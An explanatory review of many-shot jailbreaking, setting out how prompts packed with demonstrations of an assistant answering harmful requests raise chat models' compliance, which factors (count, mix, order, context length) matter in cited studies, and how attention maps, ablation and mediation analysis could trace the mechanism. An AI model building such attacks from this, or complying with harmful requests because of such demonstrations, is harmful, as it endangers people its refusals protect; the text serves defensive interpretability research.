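# Attention to In-Context Demonstrations and the Causal Pathway of Harmful Compliance

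## How demonstrations in a prompt can change whether a model refuses

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers further train the versions that serve as chat assistants, such as Claude, GPT and Llama, to refuse harmful requests, for instance for help with making a weapon. But the same model may answer a harmful request if the prompt first shows a series of exchanges in which an assistant answers other harmful requests. Each example exchange is a demonstration, and it is a harmful demonstration if the assistant in it answers a harmful request. Harmful compliance means answering a harmful request. Researchers usually measure it as a compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers, which many papers call the attack success rate.

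How the demonstrations produce this effect inside the model is much less clear than the effect itself. The model's attention heads bring information from earlier text to the current point. Anyone with access to the model's internals can record how heavily each head draws on the demonstrations, but it is disputed whether the heads that draw on them most cause the compliance.

### From a prompt to the next token

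Take the prompt "sea: mer, bread: pain, milk:". A capable model continues it with "lait", the French for milk.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta that researchers often use, the list has 4,096 entries. Researchers call the vector at each token position the residual stream. Every part of the model reads from it and adds to it, so it changes as the computation goes on. No part can erase what an earlier part added, but it can add something that cancels it.

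The model has a stack of layers, 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, and each layer has an attention part, made up of heads, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). At each position, a head assigns weights between 0 and 1 to that position and all earlier ones. The weights add up to 1, and the head copies in a mixture of transformed information from those positions in proportion to them. The MLP works on one position at a time, computing a result from the vector there and adding it to that vector. Since only attention moves information between positions, an earlier example can affect an MLP's output at a later position only through what the heads have already copied there.

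Now follow the colon after "milk". At the start the stream there holds little more than the fact that this is a colon. A head in an early layer might bring in the word just before it. Another head might draw on "mer" and "pain" and add, in effect, that a French word belongs here. An MLP that receives both pieces of information can then add a push towards "lait". After the last layer the model turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities. It picks a likely token, appends it to the text and runs again for the next one. (This division of labour is tidier than anything in a real model, where many heads and MLPs tend to share each step and it takes experiments to find out which of them matter.)

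Information can also arrive in stages. One head might move information from "mer" and "pain" to the position of "milk", and a head in a later layer might move it from there to the colon. The later head would then pass on information from the French words while giving them no attention weight.

### Refusal training and in-context learning

In the milk prompt, the model picks up the task of translation from the examples, without being told to translate. Researchers call this ability in-context learning. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, trace its first demonstration to GPT-3. They add that it also helps with summarising, arithmetic and reasoning, and that researchers are still studying how it works. In-context learning doesn't change the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, so the effect disappears when the examples are removed from the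 prompt.

Refusal training, unlike demonstrations in a prompt, changes the model's parameters. A developer starts with a model that has learned to continue text of all kinds and trains it further on conversations. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce good replies. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own replies, and a scoring procedure rewards the better ones. When a request is harmful, the good reply is a refusal. The conversations follow a fixed format in which special markers separate the system's instructions, the user's messages and the assistant's replies, and as Ackerman and Panickssery explain, the model learns to treat these roles differently. A user's message may contain anything, while the text under the assistant's marker in training is usually the kind of reply the model is supposed to produce.

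A harmful demonstration breaks that regularity because the assistant's marker now precedes a reply that the trained model would not have given. The model's parameters make a refusal more likely, while the pattern in the prompt makes an answer more likely. Both affect the scores for the first few tokens of the reply, where the model could begin either a refusal, such as "I can't", or an answer.

Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, put this contest into a formula. They treat the model as if it had a safe mode and a harmful mode, and write λ for the probability of the harmful mode before any demonstrations. Each demonstration then counts as evidence about which mode is in force. After n harmful demonstrations,

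log [P(harmful mode) / P(safe mode)] = log [λ / (1 − λ)] + n·w

where w is the average evidence from one demonstration. Refusal training makes λ small and the first term strongly negative, and the demonstrations add to the sum until it passes zero. With invented values of λ = 0.001 and w = 0.5, the harmful mode becomes the likelier one at the fourteenth demonstration. The formula describes the model from the outside, though. It would hold just as well whichever heads and MLPs did the adding.

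### Many-shot jailbreaking

For some years, a model's context window, the amount of text it could take in at once, kept such prompts short. Context windows then grew from about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023 to a million or more in some models by April 2024, according to *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), Anthropic's plain-language account of its research. The research paper, *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024), reported the effect of filling that space with hundreds of demonstrations.

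Anil and colleagues tested Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 (70B) and Mistral 7B, running most of the experiments on Claude 2.0. Five demonstrations had no effect on that model on the tasks they tried, while 256 worked consistently. The rate of harmful answers to requests about violence, deception, discrimination and regulated goods was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. On an easier test, which used yes-or-no questions to probe for traits such as psychopathy, about 128 demonstrations were enough to make all five models adopt the harmful behaviour.

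The increase follows a regular curve, but in a different quantity from the compliance rate. Anil and colleagues took particular harmful answers and computed how probable the model made them. They then used the negative logarithm of that probability, which is large for an unlikely answer and falls to zero as the answer becomes certain. Averaged over many requests, it fitted a power law in the number of demonstrations n:

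−E[log P(harmful answer | n demonstrations)] = C·n^(−α) + K

Here C sets the height of the curve, α how quickly it falls, and K the floor it approaches. Suppose, for illustration, that C is 16, α is 0.5 and K is zero. The measure is then 8 at 4 demonstrations, 4 at 16, 2 at 64 and 1 at 256, and the matching probabilities are about 0.03, 2, 14 and 37 percent. Someone who only counted harmful answers would see no effect at first and then a fairly sudden onset, even though the measure was falling steadily. This may partly explain why five demonstrations seemed to do nothing.

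The two-mode formula does not fully fit a power law. While a harmful answer is still unlikely, each demonstration in the formula lowers the negative logarithm of its probability by roughly the same amount, whereas under a power law each one lowers it by less than the one before. Zhang and colleagues also give a version that subtracts a term for demonstrations that resemble each other, which would bend the curve toward a power law.

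Anil and colleagues also found power laws on harmless tasks, including trivia and commonsense questions, and took this as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking uses the same mechanism as ordinary in-context learning. This evidence is fairly weak, because different mechanisms can produce the same curve. They themselves described two distinct mechanisms that produce power laws in a simplified model built around induction heads, which are heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. They left it to later work to test whether either mechanism operates in a real model.

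They also found that demonstrations from a range of other topics raised compliance on requests about deception, though demonstrations about discrimination alone did not. The model had no example on the same subject to copy from, so something more general must have carried over.

Further refusal training raised C but left α about the same, even when Anil and colleagues trained models on prompts with up to ten harmful demonstrations. In the illustration above, doubling C would raise the number of demonstrations needed from 256 to 1,024, so the training would only delay compliance. Ackerman and Panickssery later got a better result with Llama-3.1-8B, where fine-tuning on about 4,000 examples flattened the slope itself. Their training prompts contained up to 65 harmful demonstrations, which may explain the difference, but they studied one small model and tested it with at most 48 demonstrations.

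Newer models vary a good deal in how often they answer harmful requests after harmful demonstrations. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered about 10 percent of such requests, against 63.5 percent for Llama-3.1-8B on one benchmark. The paper's defence, a single fixed example of a refusal at the end of the prompt, lowered all of these rates to about 4 percent. Zhang and colleagues saw the rate rise from 10.8 to 46.9 percent in GPT-5.4 and from 19.3 to 50.5 percent in Gemini 3.5 as they went from no demonstrations to twelve, but their prompts seem to have also contained adversarial perturbations, so these figures do not isolate the effect of plain demonstrations. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, found that the length of the context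 mattered more than how harmful its examples were.

### Two pictures of the cause

All of this evidence is about the models' inputs and outputs. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) found that compliance rose with the share of harmful demonstrations in three open models and stayed low in a fourth, GPT-OSS-20B. They left the internal circuits for later research. At least two quite different explanations fit the behaviour.

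One hypothesis is that the attention heads that attend to the demonstrations cause the model to comply. At the end of the prompt, just before the reply, these heads read from the earlier exchanges that the assistant keeps answering and add this information to the residual stream. Later layers use it to raise the scores of tokens that begin an answer. If so, a map of attention would show which heads cause compliance, and disabling them should restore the refusals.

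In the rival explanation, the same heads attend just as strongly to the demonstrations but copy something other than compliance, perhaps the format of the replies. Demonstrations can pass on format without compliance. Dai and Patel report that when the replies in the demonstrations all began with "Answer:", Llama-3.1-8B began 86.9 percent of its refusals with that word. Other heads might carry the information that leads to compliance, gathering it earlier, at the tokens of the harmful request, where MLPs could change how the rest of the model processes the request. A head that barely attends to the demonstrations could then carry the result to the end of the prompt. If so, disabling the heads that attend most strongly to the demonstrations would disrupt the format but leave the compliance rate roughly unchanged.

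The attention map could be identical in both cases. The truth may also lie somewhere between them, with part of the effect on each route, or differ from one model to the next. Researchers have four main kinds of evidence to go on:

- Attention weights record how heavily each head draws on the demonstrations while the model runs undisturbed.
- Head ablation replaces the output of one head, or of a chosen set, with zero, an average or its output on another prompt, to see whether compliance changes.
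- Layer ablation does the same to a whole layer, or to its attention part or its MLP alone.
- Route-level interventions either insert an internal state from one run into another (activation patching) or forbid chosen positions to attend to chosen others (attention knockout).

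## What it means for a pathway to carry harmful compliance

Suppose a model answers 60 percent of harmful requests after a set of harmful demonstrations and 20 percent after some other context. The difference of 40 percentage points is the total effect of the demonstrations relative to that context. The causal pathway is the route through the model by which the demonstrations produce this difference. An attention head that helps the model work out what the user is asking may matter a great deal to compliance in both contexts without contributing to the difference between them.

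### Direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis divides an effect among the pathways that produce it. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, uses the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches tend to take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. If it does, aspirin is a mediator, because the drug affects the disease partly by changing how much aspirin patients take. The drug's direct effect is the change in outcome, compared with no drug, when patients take the drug but their aspirin is held at the level they would have taken without it. Its indirect effect is the change when patients don't take the drug but are given the aspirin they would have taken with it.

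A doctor cannot observe the same patient both with and without a drug. The equivalent comparison is fairly easy with a language model, because a researcher can run it on two prompts and copy an internal value from one run into the other. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought this method to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, with gender stereotypes as their test case. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1 percent and "she" 22.4 percent, a ratio of "he" to "she" of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio was 13.1. They looked for the neurons that carried such changes and, using a related set of sentences, for the attention heads. In the small version of GPT-2, changing the attention weights of 10 heads had as much effect as changing those of all 144.

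For harmful compliance, H denotes the harmful demonstrations, C the comparison context, and M the mediator, such as the outputs of a few heads. Y(H, M(C)) is then compliance when the prompt contains the harmful demonstrations but the heads' outputs come from the run on the comparison context.

Total effect = Y(H, M(H)) − Y(C, M(C))

Direct effect = Y(H, M(C)) − Y(C, M(C))

Indirect effect = Y(C, M(H)) − Y(C, M(C))

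Let Y be a compliance score, the model's preference for beginning a compliant answer minus its preference for beginning a refusal. The model complies when Y is above zero. Suppose Y is −4 in the comparison context and +2 after the demonstrations, a total effect of 6. If the heads work independently of everything else, copying their outputs from the demonstration run into the comparison run might raise Y to −2, an indirect effect of 2. Holding the heads at their comparison values while the model processes the demonstrations would then give a Y of 0, a direct effect of 4, and the two effects add up to 6.

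But the heads' information might matter only if other parts of the model have also processed the demonstrations. Then both mixed runs could stay at −4, and the direct and indirect effects would both be zero even though the total effect is still 6. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when on the drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The drug helps this patient but has no direct effect, and if aspirin alone does nothing, the drug has no indirect effect either.

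A researcher could also start from the run with the demonstrations and remove the heads' contribution, which measures Y(H, M(H)) − Y(H, M(C)). When the parts work independently, this is 2, the same as the indirect effect. When they depend on each other, it is 6, even though copying the heads' outputs in had no effect. So two studies of the same heads could both be right even if one found an effect by removing their contribution and the other found none by inserting it.

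Vig and colleagues found that for attention heads the direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total effect, which surprised them in such a non-linear model. For neurons in the small GPT-2, by contrast, the separate effects summed to 4.0, while changing all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. I see no general reason to expect either pattern for harmful compliance.

A claim about a pathway is informative only if the mediator is a small part of the model. A mediator that includes every internal value the demonstrations can act through carries the whole effect by definition.

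### Reading, necessity, sufficiency and mediation

Researchers can mean at least four things when they say that a head is involved in compliance after harmful demonstrations:

- The head reads the demonstrations, in that it gives their tokens a large share of its attention.
- The head is necessary for compliance, in that the model refuses if someone takes away the head's contribution.
- The head is sufficient for compliance, in that the model complies without the demonstrations if someone sets the head's output to a suitable value.
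- The head carries the demonstrations' effect, in that the demonstrations change its output and this change raises compliance.

A head that reads the demonstrations can be unnecessary for harmful compliance because it copies only their format, or because another head does the same job. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates the second case with a philosopher's example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. The bottle would still have broken if either rock alone had been removed, so removing one rock at a time would identify neither as a cause. Mueller concedes that nobody had yet shown a clear case of this in a large language model, and that the effects of parallel causes in networks more often add up, so removing one still has a measurable effect. Researchers have observed a related problem, though, in backup heads, which take over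 when another head fails.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a toy example of a head that is necessary but not sufficient. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" because a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds to the combination. Without the head, the model fails to produce "Prize". But copying the head's output into a run on two random words does not produce "Prize" either, because "Peace" is still missing.

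A component can be sufficient to cause compliance without mediating the effect of harmful demonstrations, and this case is perhaps the easiest to overlook. Forcing the output of a component that helps produce refusals to an extreme value might make the model comply with everything, yet harmful demonstrations might leave that component unchanged and work through something else. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as its worked example of this kind of overreach. Changing a layer's activations and seeing refusal change is evidence of what the intervention does on the prompts tested, but it doesn't establish that the layer contains the refusal mechanism. Finding that the activations predict refusal is weaker evidence, since something earlier in the model could be causing both. An attention map is also an observation of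 this weaker kind.

Showing that the demonstrations change a head's output, and that removing the head changes compliance, is not enough to establish mediation. Mueller explains why with the example of a hiker who ducks to avoid a rolling boulder and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but the boulder did not save the hiker's life. Similarly, a head might bring both the format of the demonstrations and the subject of the request to the end of the prompt. The demonstrations change its output by adding the format, but removing the head lowers compliance because it no longer supplies the subject. The demonstrations could still raise compliance entirely by another route. To rule this out, a researcher has to give the head the output it would have had in the other context, with or without the demonstrations, as activation patching does, without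 intervening on anything else in the run.

### Choosing the comparison context

All of these effects depend on the comparison prompt C. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Comparing it with "The Louvre is in" picks out the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while comparing it with an Italian version picks out the parts that deal with the language. Neither comparison can find a part that does the same thing in both of its prompts.

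If C is the bare request, the prompt with demonstrations differs from it in several ways. It is much longer, contains earlier turns, has a format to copy, shows an assistant being helpful, and includes harmful material. Kim and colleagues found that context length alone can raise compliance. Using neutral text of the same length as C would remove only the difference in length. Benign demonstrations, in which the assistant answers harmless requests, can also match the turns and the format, so the main remaining difference is the harmfulness of the exchanges.

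Benign demonstrations can have effects of their own, however. In Llama-3.1-8B, Dai and Patel found that 64 demonstrations, a quarter of them harmful, lowered compliance by 10.5 percentage points relative to no demonstrations. Compliance generally rose with the harmful share, so the same prompt would probably raise compliance relative to 64 benign demonstrations. A search for the attention heads behind the effect would therefore look for a cause of refusal under the first baseline and a cause of compliance under the second.

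Demonstrations in which the assistant refuses harmful requests would keep the subject matter and change only the replies, but they push the model towards refusal, as the one-demonstration defence of Chen and colleagues shows. The total effect would then include that push.

### Mixing harmful and benign demonstrations

Dai and Patel varied the mix of harmful and benign demonstrations. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-4-31B, OLMo-3.1-32B and GPT-OSS-20B on 1,404 harmful queries from three benchmarks, running each query with two random samples of demonstrations. They set out three hypotheses. The first is that the model learns a general rule that the assistant complies, so only the total number of demonstrations should matter. The second is that benign demonstrations are uninformative because the model answers harmless requests anyway, so only the number of harmful demonstrations should matter.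 The third is that both numbers matter, with benign demonstrations either adding to harmful compliance or diluting it.

The test of the total-count hypothesis fixed the number of demonstrations at values from 4 to 128 and varied the harmful share. Compliance changed significantly with the share at every size in Llama, Gemma and OLMo, which rules out the hypothesis for those three models. The evidence is weaker for GPT-OSS-20B, where the differences were small and disappeared when the benign demonstrations were harmless rewrites of the harmful requests, with a similar sentence structure and length. For the other three models, the rewrites gave the same pattern as ordinary chat requests, so length or style is an unlikely explanation. However, a rewrite changes both the request and the answer, so the experiment can't show which of them matters.

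They then fixed the number of harmful demonstrations, N_h, at 8, 16 or 32, varied the number of benign ones, N_b, and fitted a logistic regression:

log [P(comply) / P(refuse)] = β₀ + β₁·log(N_h + 1) + β₂·log(N_b + 1)

A β₂ near zero supports the harmful-count hypothesis, a negative value means dilution, and a positive value means that benign demonstrations add to harmful compliance.

| Model | Compliance with no demonstrations | β₂ | p-value |
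|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | −0.178 | below 0.001 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | −0.201 | below 0.001 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | −0.012 | 0.11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.032 | 0.011 |

If the logarithms are natural, going from no benign demonstrations to 31 would roughly halve the odds of compliance in Gemma and Llama and raise them by about 12 percent in GPT-OSS-20B. The benign demonstrations came first in these prompts, so adding more did not move the harmful ones further from the request. The dilution in Llama and Gemma seems solid. I put less weight on the GPT-OSS-20B result because the test treats all roughly 42,000 responses as independent, even though the same queries recur in every condition.

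The effect of benign demonstrations also changed during training. Dai and Patel could test versions of OLMo from successive stages. After supervised fine-tuning, β₂ was +0.092, so benign demonstrations made the model more willing to answer harmful requests. The next stage was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. After that stage, β₂ was −0.011, no longer distinguishable from zero, and it remained indistinguishable from zero after the final stage of reinforcement learning. Dai and Patel call preference optimisation the critical stage, but the evidence comes from one model family, and they leave open whether the model's representation of harmful requests changed.

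The order of the demonstrations also affected compliance. With 32 of each kind, compliance was highest when the harmful ones came last, just before the request. Putting them last rather than first raised compliance by about 35 percentage points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo, but hardly changed it in GPT-OSS-20B. Putting them in the middle had about the same effect as putting them first. A comparison context therefore has to match the order of the demonstrations as well as their number.

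### Copying the format without complying

Dai and Patel also gave every reply in the demonstrations a fixed opening, either "Answer:" or "Sure I can help with that!", and measured how often the models copied it. Llama copied "Answer:" in 86 to 92 percent of its replies, regardless of what share of the demonstrations was harmful. But its compliance, measured in separate runs without the fixed opening, rose from 10.5 points below the no-demonstration baseline to 17 points above it as that share increased from a quarter to three quarters.

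Gemma showed nearly the opposite pattern. Its compliance rose by 34 to 42 points over the same range of mixtures, but it copied "Answer:" in under 3 percent of replies. It copied the "Sure" opening in about half of its compliant replies and in almost none of its refusals.

In Llama, at least, the demonstrations affect both format and compliance, and the two can vary separately. If the heads that attend most strongly to the demonstrations affect only the format, an attention map would look much the same whether a quarter or three quarters of the demonstrations were harmful. Format and compliance are not completely independent, though, because using the "Sure" opening in the demonstrations also changed the compliance rate. It rose in Llama and OLMo and fell by 19 to 23 points in Gemma.

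Dai and Patel suggest that in Gemma, refusal determines whether the model attends to signals in the context. But they recorded no attention weights, so Gemma's heads might attend to the format just as Llama's do, and later layers might still produce a standard refusal.

Comparing harmful demonstrations with benign ones can separate copying from harmful compliance. If both sets begin with "Answer:", copying that word contributes little to the difference between them, even if the model attends to it strongly.

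### Measuring the outcome

The simplest way to measure compliance is to search each reply for stock refusal phrases such as "I can't" and count any reply without one as compliant. Many studies instead ask a second language model, called a judge, to classify the reply. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight such measures on the same 1,040 responses from Llama-2 and Llama-3 to an automated attack that does not rely on demonstrations. The measured success rate ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 percent. Human labellers found 48 successes. Phrase matching missed 7 of these and counted 27 replies that the labellers did not, while one widely used classifier missed 21 and added 6. When a judge scored replies from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6 percent if scores of 3 and above counted as successes, but 1.3 percent if only a 5 did.

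A measure's errors would largely cancel in the total effect if they were the same in both contexts, but they may differ. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), a judge model agreed with human raters on 94.8 percent of 97 replies, and all five of its errors counted a safe reply as compliant. The errors were concentrated in one control condition, where the compliance rate was 32.3 percent by the judge's labels and far lower by the human raters' labels.

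Whether a reply refuses is also a separate question from whether it helps. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), human and model judges agreed in 97 percent of tasks on whether a reply was acceptable, but on two of the datasets they disagreed in 8 percent of tasks on whether it was a refusal. One judge ruled that a model had kept a password secret because the model said it could not reveal the password, although the same reply gave it away. Dai and Patel's compliance rate is the share of replies that their judge did not classify as refusals, so an evasive or muddled reply may count as compliance.

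Experiments on a model's internals often use a next-token score instead, such as the compliance score above. It takes little compute and captures partial effects. If six heads each add 1 to a score that starts at −4, a count of compliant replies would not change until the fifth head takes the score above zero, and that head would appear responsible for the whole effect. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore prefer a difference between two tokens' scores for exploratory work. They warn against using probabilities because the same increase of 2 in a token's score can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it starts.

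However, a next-token score covers only the beginning of the reply, and a model may start with "Sure" and then refuse. The format also causes a problem here, because after demonstrations that begin with "Answer:", Llama usually produces that word whether or not it then refuses. A first-token score would therefore be a poor measure of compliance.

The score can also rise because an intervention has damaged the model. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a damaged model tends to spread its probability more evenly over all tokens, which moves a difference between two of them towards zero. A compliance score might go from −4 to −1 because the model has lost its tendency to refuse or its ability to write coherent sentences. Reading some of the replies usually shows which. For this reason, the human raters in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* labelled coherence separately. Nearly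 every reply was coherent, which made their agreement on the exceptions hard to assess, and the study used the label only as a rough screen for incoherent replies.

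## What an attention weight measures and what it leaves out

An attention weight sets how much a head draws on one position. An attention map doesn't show what the head copies from that position or what the rest of the model does with it.

### How a head computes its output

At each token position, a head computes three short vectors from the residual stream, using matrices learned in training. Researchers call them the query, the key and the value. To set how much position i draws on position j, the head takes the dot product of the query q_i and the key k_j, which is large when the two vectors point in similar directions. The softmax function then turns these matches into weights:

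α_ij = exp(q_i·k_j / √d) / Σ_w exp(q_i·k_w / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in a key, 128 in Llama-3.1-8B, and w runs over every position up to and including i.

A weight therefore depends on the rest of the prompt as well as on the match between i and j. Suppose one token has a match of 3, after division by √d, and all the others have a match of 0. With 20 other tokens, the first gets a weight of 0.50. With 200, it gets 0.09, although its key and the query are unchanged. A long block of demonstrations can also collect a lot of attention without matching the query. If demonstrations make up 95 percent of the prompt, a head that weights all tokens equally has an attention mass of 0.95 on them.

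The head's output at position i, the vector it adds to the residual stream there, is a weighted sum:

h_i = Σ_j α_ij·f(x_j), where f(x_j) = W_O·W_V·x_j

The vector x_j is the residual stream at position j, the matrix W_V turns it into the value, and W_O turns the value into a vector long enough to add to the residual stream. (Both formulas leave out some details, such as the rescaling of x_j before the head reads it.)

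*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) divides an attention head into two separable parts. The query-key part determines where the head attends, and the value-output part, W_O·W_V, determines what it copies from any position it attends to. The paper describes a thought experiment in which someone runs the model once, records all the attention weights, and runs it again with the attention weights frozen at those values. In the second run, one could replace W_O·W_V with a matrix that copies the format of the replies instead of the fact that the assistant answered. This would change the head's output without changing its attention map.

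The separation also limits what a single head can do. Once the weight on a token is set, what the head copies from it doesn't depend on the position that receives the copy. In small one-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found heads that raised the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", and these heads unavoidably raised "keep … in bay" too. By the same reasoning, whether the current request is harmful or harmless can change how much a head at the end of the prompt attends to a demonstration token, but not what the head copies from it.

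Weights are also never negative, whereas a head's contribution to the compliance score can be. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, show how this can mislead in a single-layer model that classifies reviews as positive or negative. In their example, attention ranked "popular" as the most important word, while every other method they tried disagreed. Two of those methods also marked "questionable" as counting against a positive verdict, which an attention weight has no way to express. (Their paper is part of a long-running debate on whether attention weights can serve as explanations at all.)

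A more informative quantity takes the direction of the copied vectors into account. Let u be the direction in the residual stream that raises the compliance score. The head's direct contribution to the score at the last position is then

Σ_j α_ij·s_j, where s_j = u·f(x_j)

An attention map gives every α_ij and none of the s_j.

### Large weights on small vectors

A heavily weighted token can have little influence, most simply when f(x_j) is close to zero. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured how often this happens in BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words. They ran BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages and recorded the length of each weighted vector, α_ij·f(x_j), in all 144 heads. The heads gave large weights to punctuation and to a special token that separates paragraphs, but the weighted vectors for these tokens were short,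 so the tokens contributed little.

The weights and the vector lengths partly cancelled out. For the separator token, the rank correlation between them was −0.69, so the heads that gave it the most weight tended to copy the shortest vectors from it. For ordinary words, the correlation was close to zero. Common words had shorter vectors than rare ones, but their weights barely reflected this difference. In the head where the lengths varied most, the longest vector was about 13 times as long as the shortest.

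Modern chat models have a more extreme version of the same pattern. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that beyond the first two layers of Llama-2-7B, nearly all heads attend heavily to the first token of the text, whatever it is. They named such tokens attention sinks and attributed them to the softmax, which forces the weights to add up to 1. Even when no token is relevant to a head, its weight must go somewhere, and the first token is convenient because every later position can attend to it.

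In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found that the values at the first token are much smaller than elsewhere, so attending to it adds little to the residual stream. With short texts, 99 percent of the heads in Llama-3-8B gave the first token an average weight above 0.3, and training the model for chat hardly changed this figure. No sinks appeared when the researchers trained models of up to a billion parameters with attention weights that did not have to sum to 1, which supports the softmax explanation.

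Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks are useful to a model because they keep information from different tokens from blending too much as it passes through many layers. They report that in a typical prompt, almost 80 percent of the attention in Llama 405B goes to the first token. They also examined a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends to it and copies a large vector. Otherwise it attends to the first token, which has the smallest value vector, and does almost nothing. A large weight on the first token therefore often means that the head is contributing very little.

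Sinks matter because of the share of attention they take, though their content hardly matters. Xiao and colleagues let Llama-2-13B attend only to the most recent 1,024 tokens of a book, so that the first tokens dropped out. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, rose to 5,158. It was 5.40 when they also kept the first four tokens, and 5.60 when they replaced those four with line breaks. If a head has a weight of 0.80 on the first token, 0.15 on the demonstrations and 0.05 on everything else, then without the first token the same matches would give the demonstrations a weight of 0.75, and the head would copy five times as much from them.

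Sinks can make the attention mass on demonstrations understate how strongly a head favors them. The head just described has a mass of only 0.15, but it puts three quarters of its non-sink attention on the demonstrations. Sinks can also inflate the mass if some of the demonstration tokens are themselves sinks. Demonstrations are full of role markers, line breaks and punctuation, and sinks do occur beyond the first position. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) found them at language tags and punctuation marks in a translation model, and recommends filtering out such tokens before any analysis of the weights. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) studied ten models that process both images and text. In seven, it found image tokens acting as sinks, which took between a quarter and four fifths of the attention within the image. In the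 other three, they took at most 12 percent. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) concludes that different architectures produce sinks by different mechanisms, so each model needs a separate check of which demonstration tokens, if any, act as sinks.

A related problem arises when several tokens have similar values. If the marker before each reply has nearly the same f(x_j) in every demonstration, a head can move its attention from the third marker to the fortieth with almost no change to its output. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved a general version of this in *On Identifiability in Transformers*. When a prompt has more tokens than a value has entries, infinitely many sets of weights generally produce exactly the same output. Values in Llama-3.1-8B have 128 entries, so a 10,000-token prompt leaves at least 9,871 independent ways to shift the weights without changing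 the output.

The proof allows alternative weights that the head's own queries and keys could not have produced, and a researcher can always record the weights the model used. But two attention maps may differ even when the head does the same thing. Brunner and colleagues propose subtracting the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. In BERT, this removed the peak of attention on the separator token in the middle layers, which agrees with the vector lengths. The corrected weights can be negative. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) offers a different correction that keeps them a probability distribution.

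### Positions that hold information from other tokens

An attention map labels each position with its token, but after the first layer, the residual stream at that position also contains information that earlier heads added from other positions.

Brunner and colleagues measured how strongly each vector in BERT responded to small changes in each input token. After the first of the 12 layers, the token at a vector's own position accounted for a median of 30.6 percent of the vector's total response. That share fell to 14.4 percent after layer 6 and 10.7 percent after the last layer. Even so, a linear calculation could recover 93 percent of the tokens from the last layer, and at about 70 percent of positions the token there was still the largest single contributor. So the usual token labels on an attention map carry some information, but they leave out most of what a position responds to.

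These figures may not carry over to many-shot prompts, where the request can be thousands of tokens away from the first demonstration. The passages had fewer than a hundred tokens, and most of the mixing was between nearby tokens. If Barbero and colleagues are right, sinks also limit mixing. When they changed one word in the input to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the model if they had removed the first token.

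BERT also differs from a chat model in that its positions can draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones. In a chat model, the demonstrations come before the request, so information can pass from the demonstrations to the request but not back. Attention to the demonstrations therefore draws only on them or on earlier text, such as the system's instructions. But attention to the request may also draw on information from the demonstrations, and the attention mass on the demonstrations doesn't include that information.

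Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tested how much the mixing of information between tokens matters for interpreting attention weights. They trained a small six-layer model to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the answer depends on "key". To find out which words the model relied on, they replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and measured the effect on the prediction. The average rank correlation between these effects and the attention weights was 0.69 in the first layer and between −0.11 and 0.29 in the other five.

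They then corrected the weights for mixing. Their method of attention rollout treats each weight as the proportion of information that passes from one position to another. Since each position also keeps what it already had, the method averages the attention weights with a full weight of 1 on the position itself:

A = 0.5·W_att + 0.5·I

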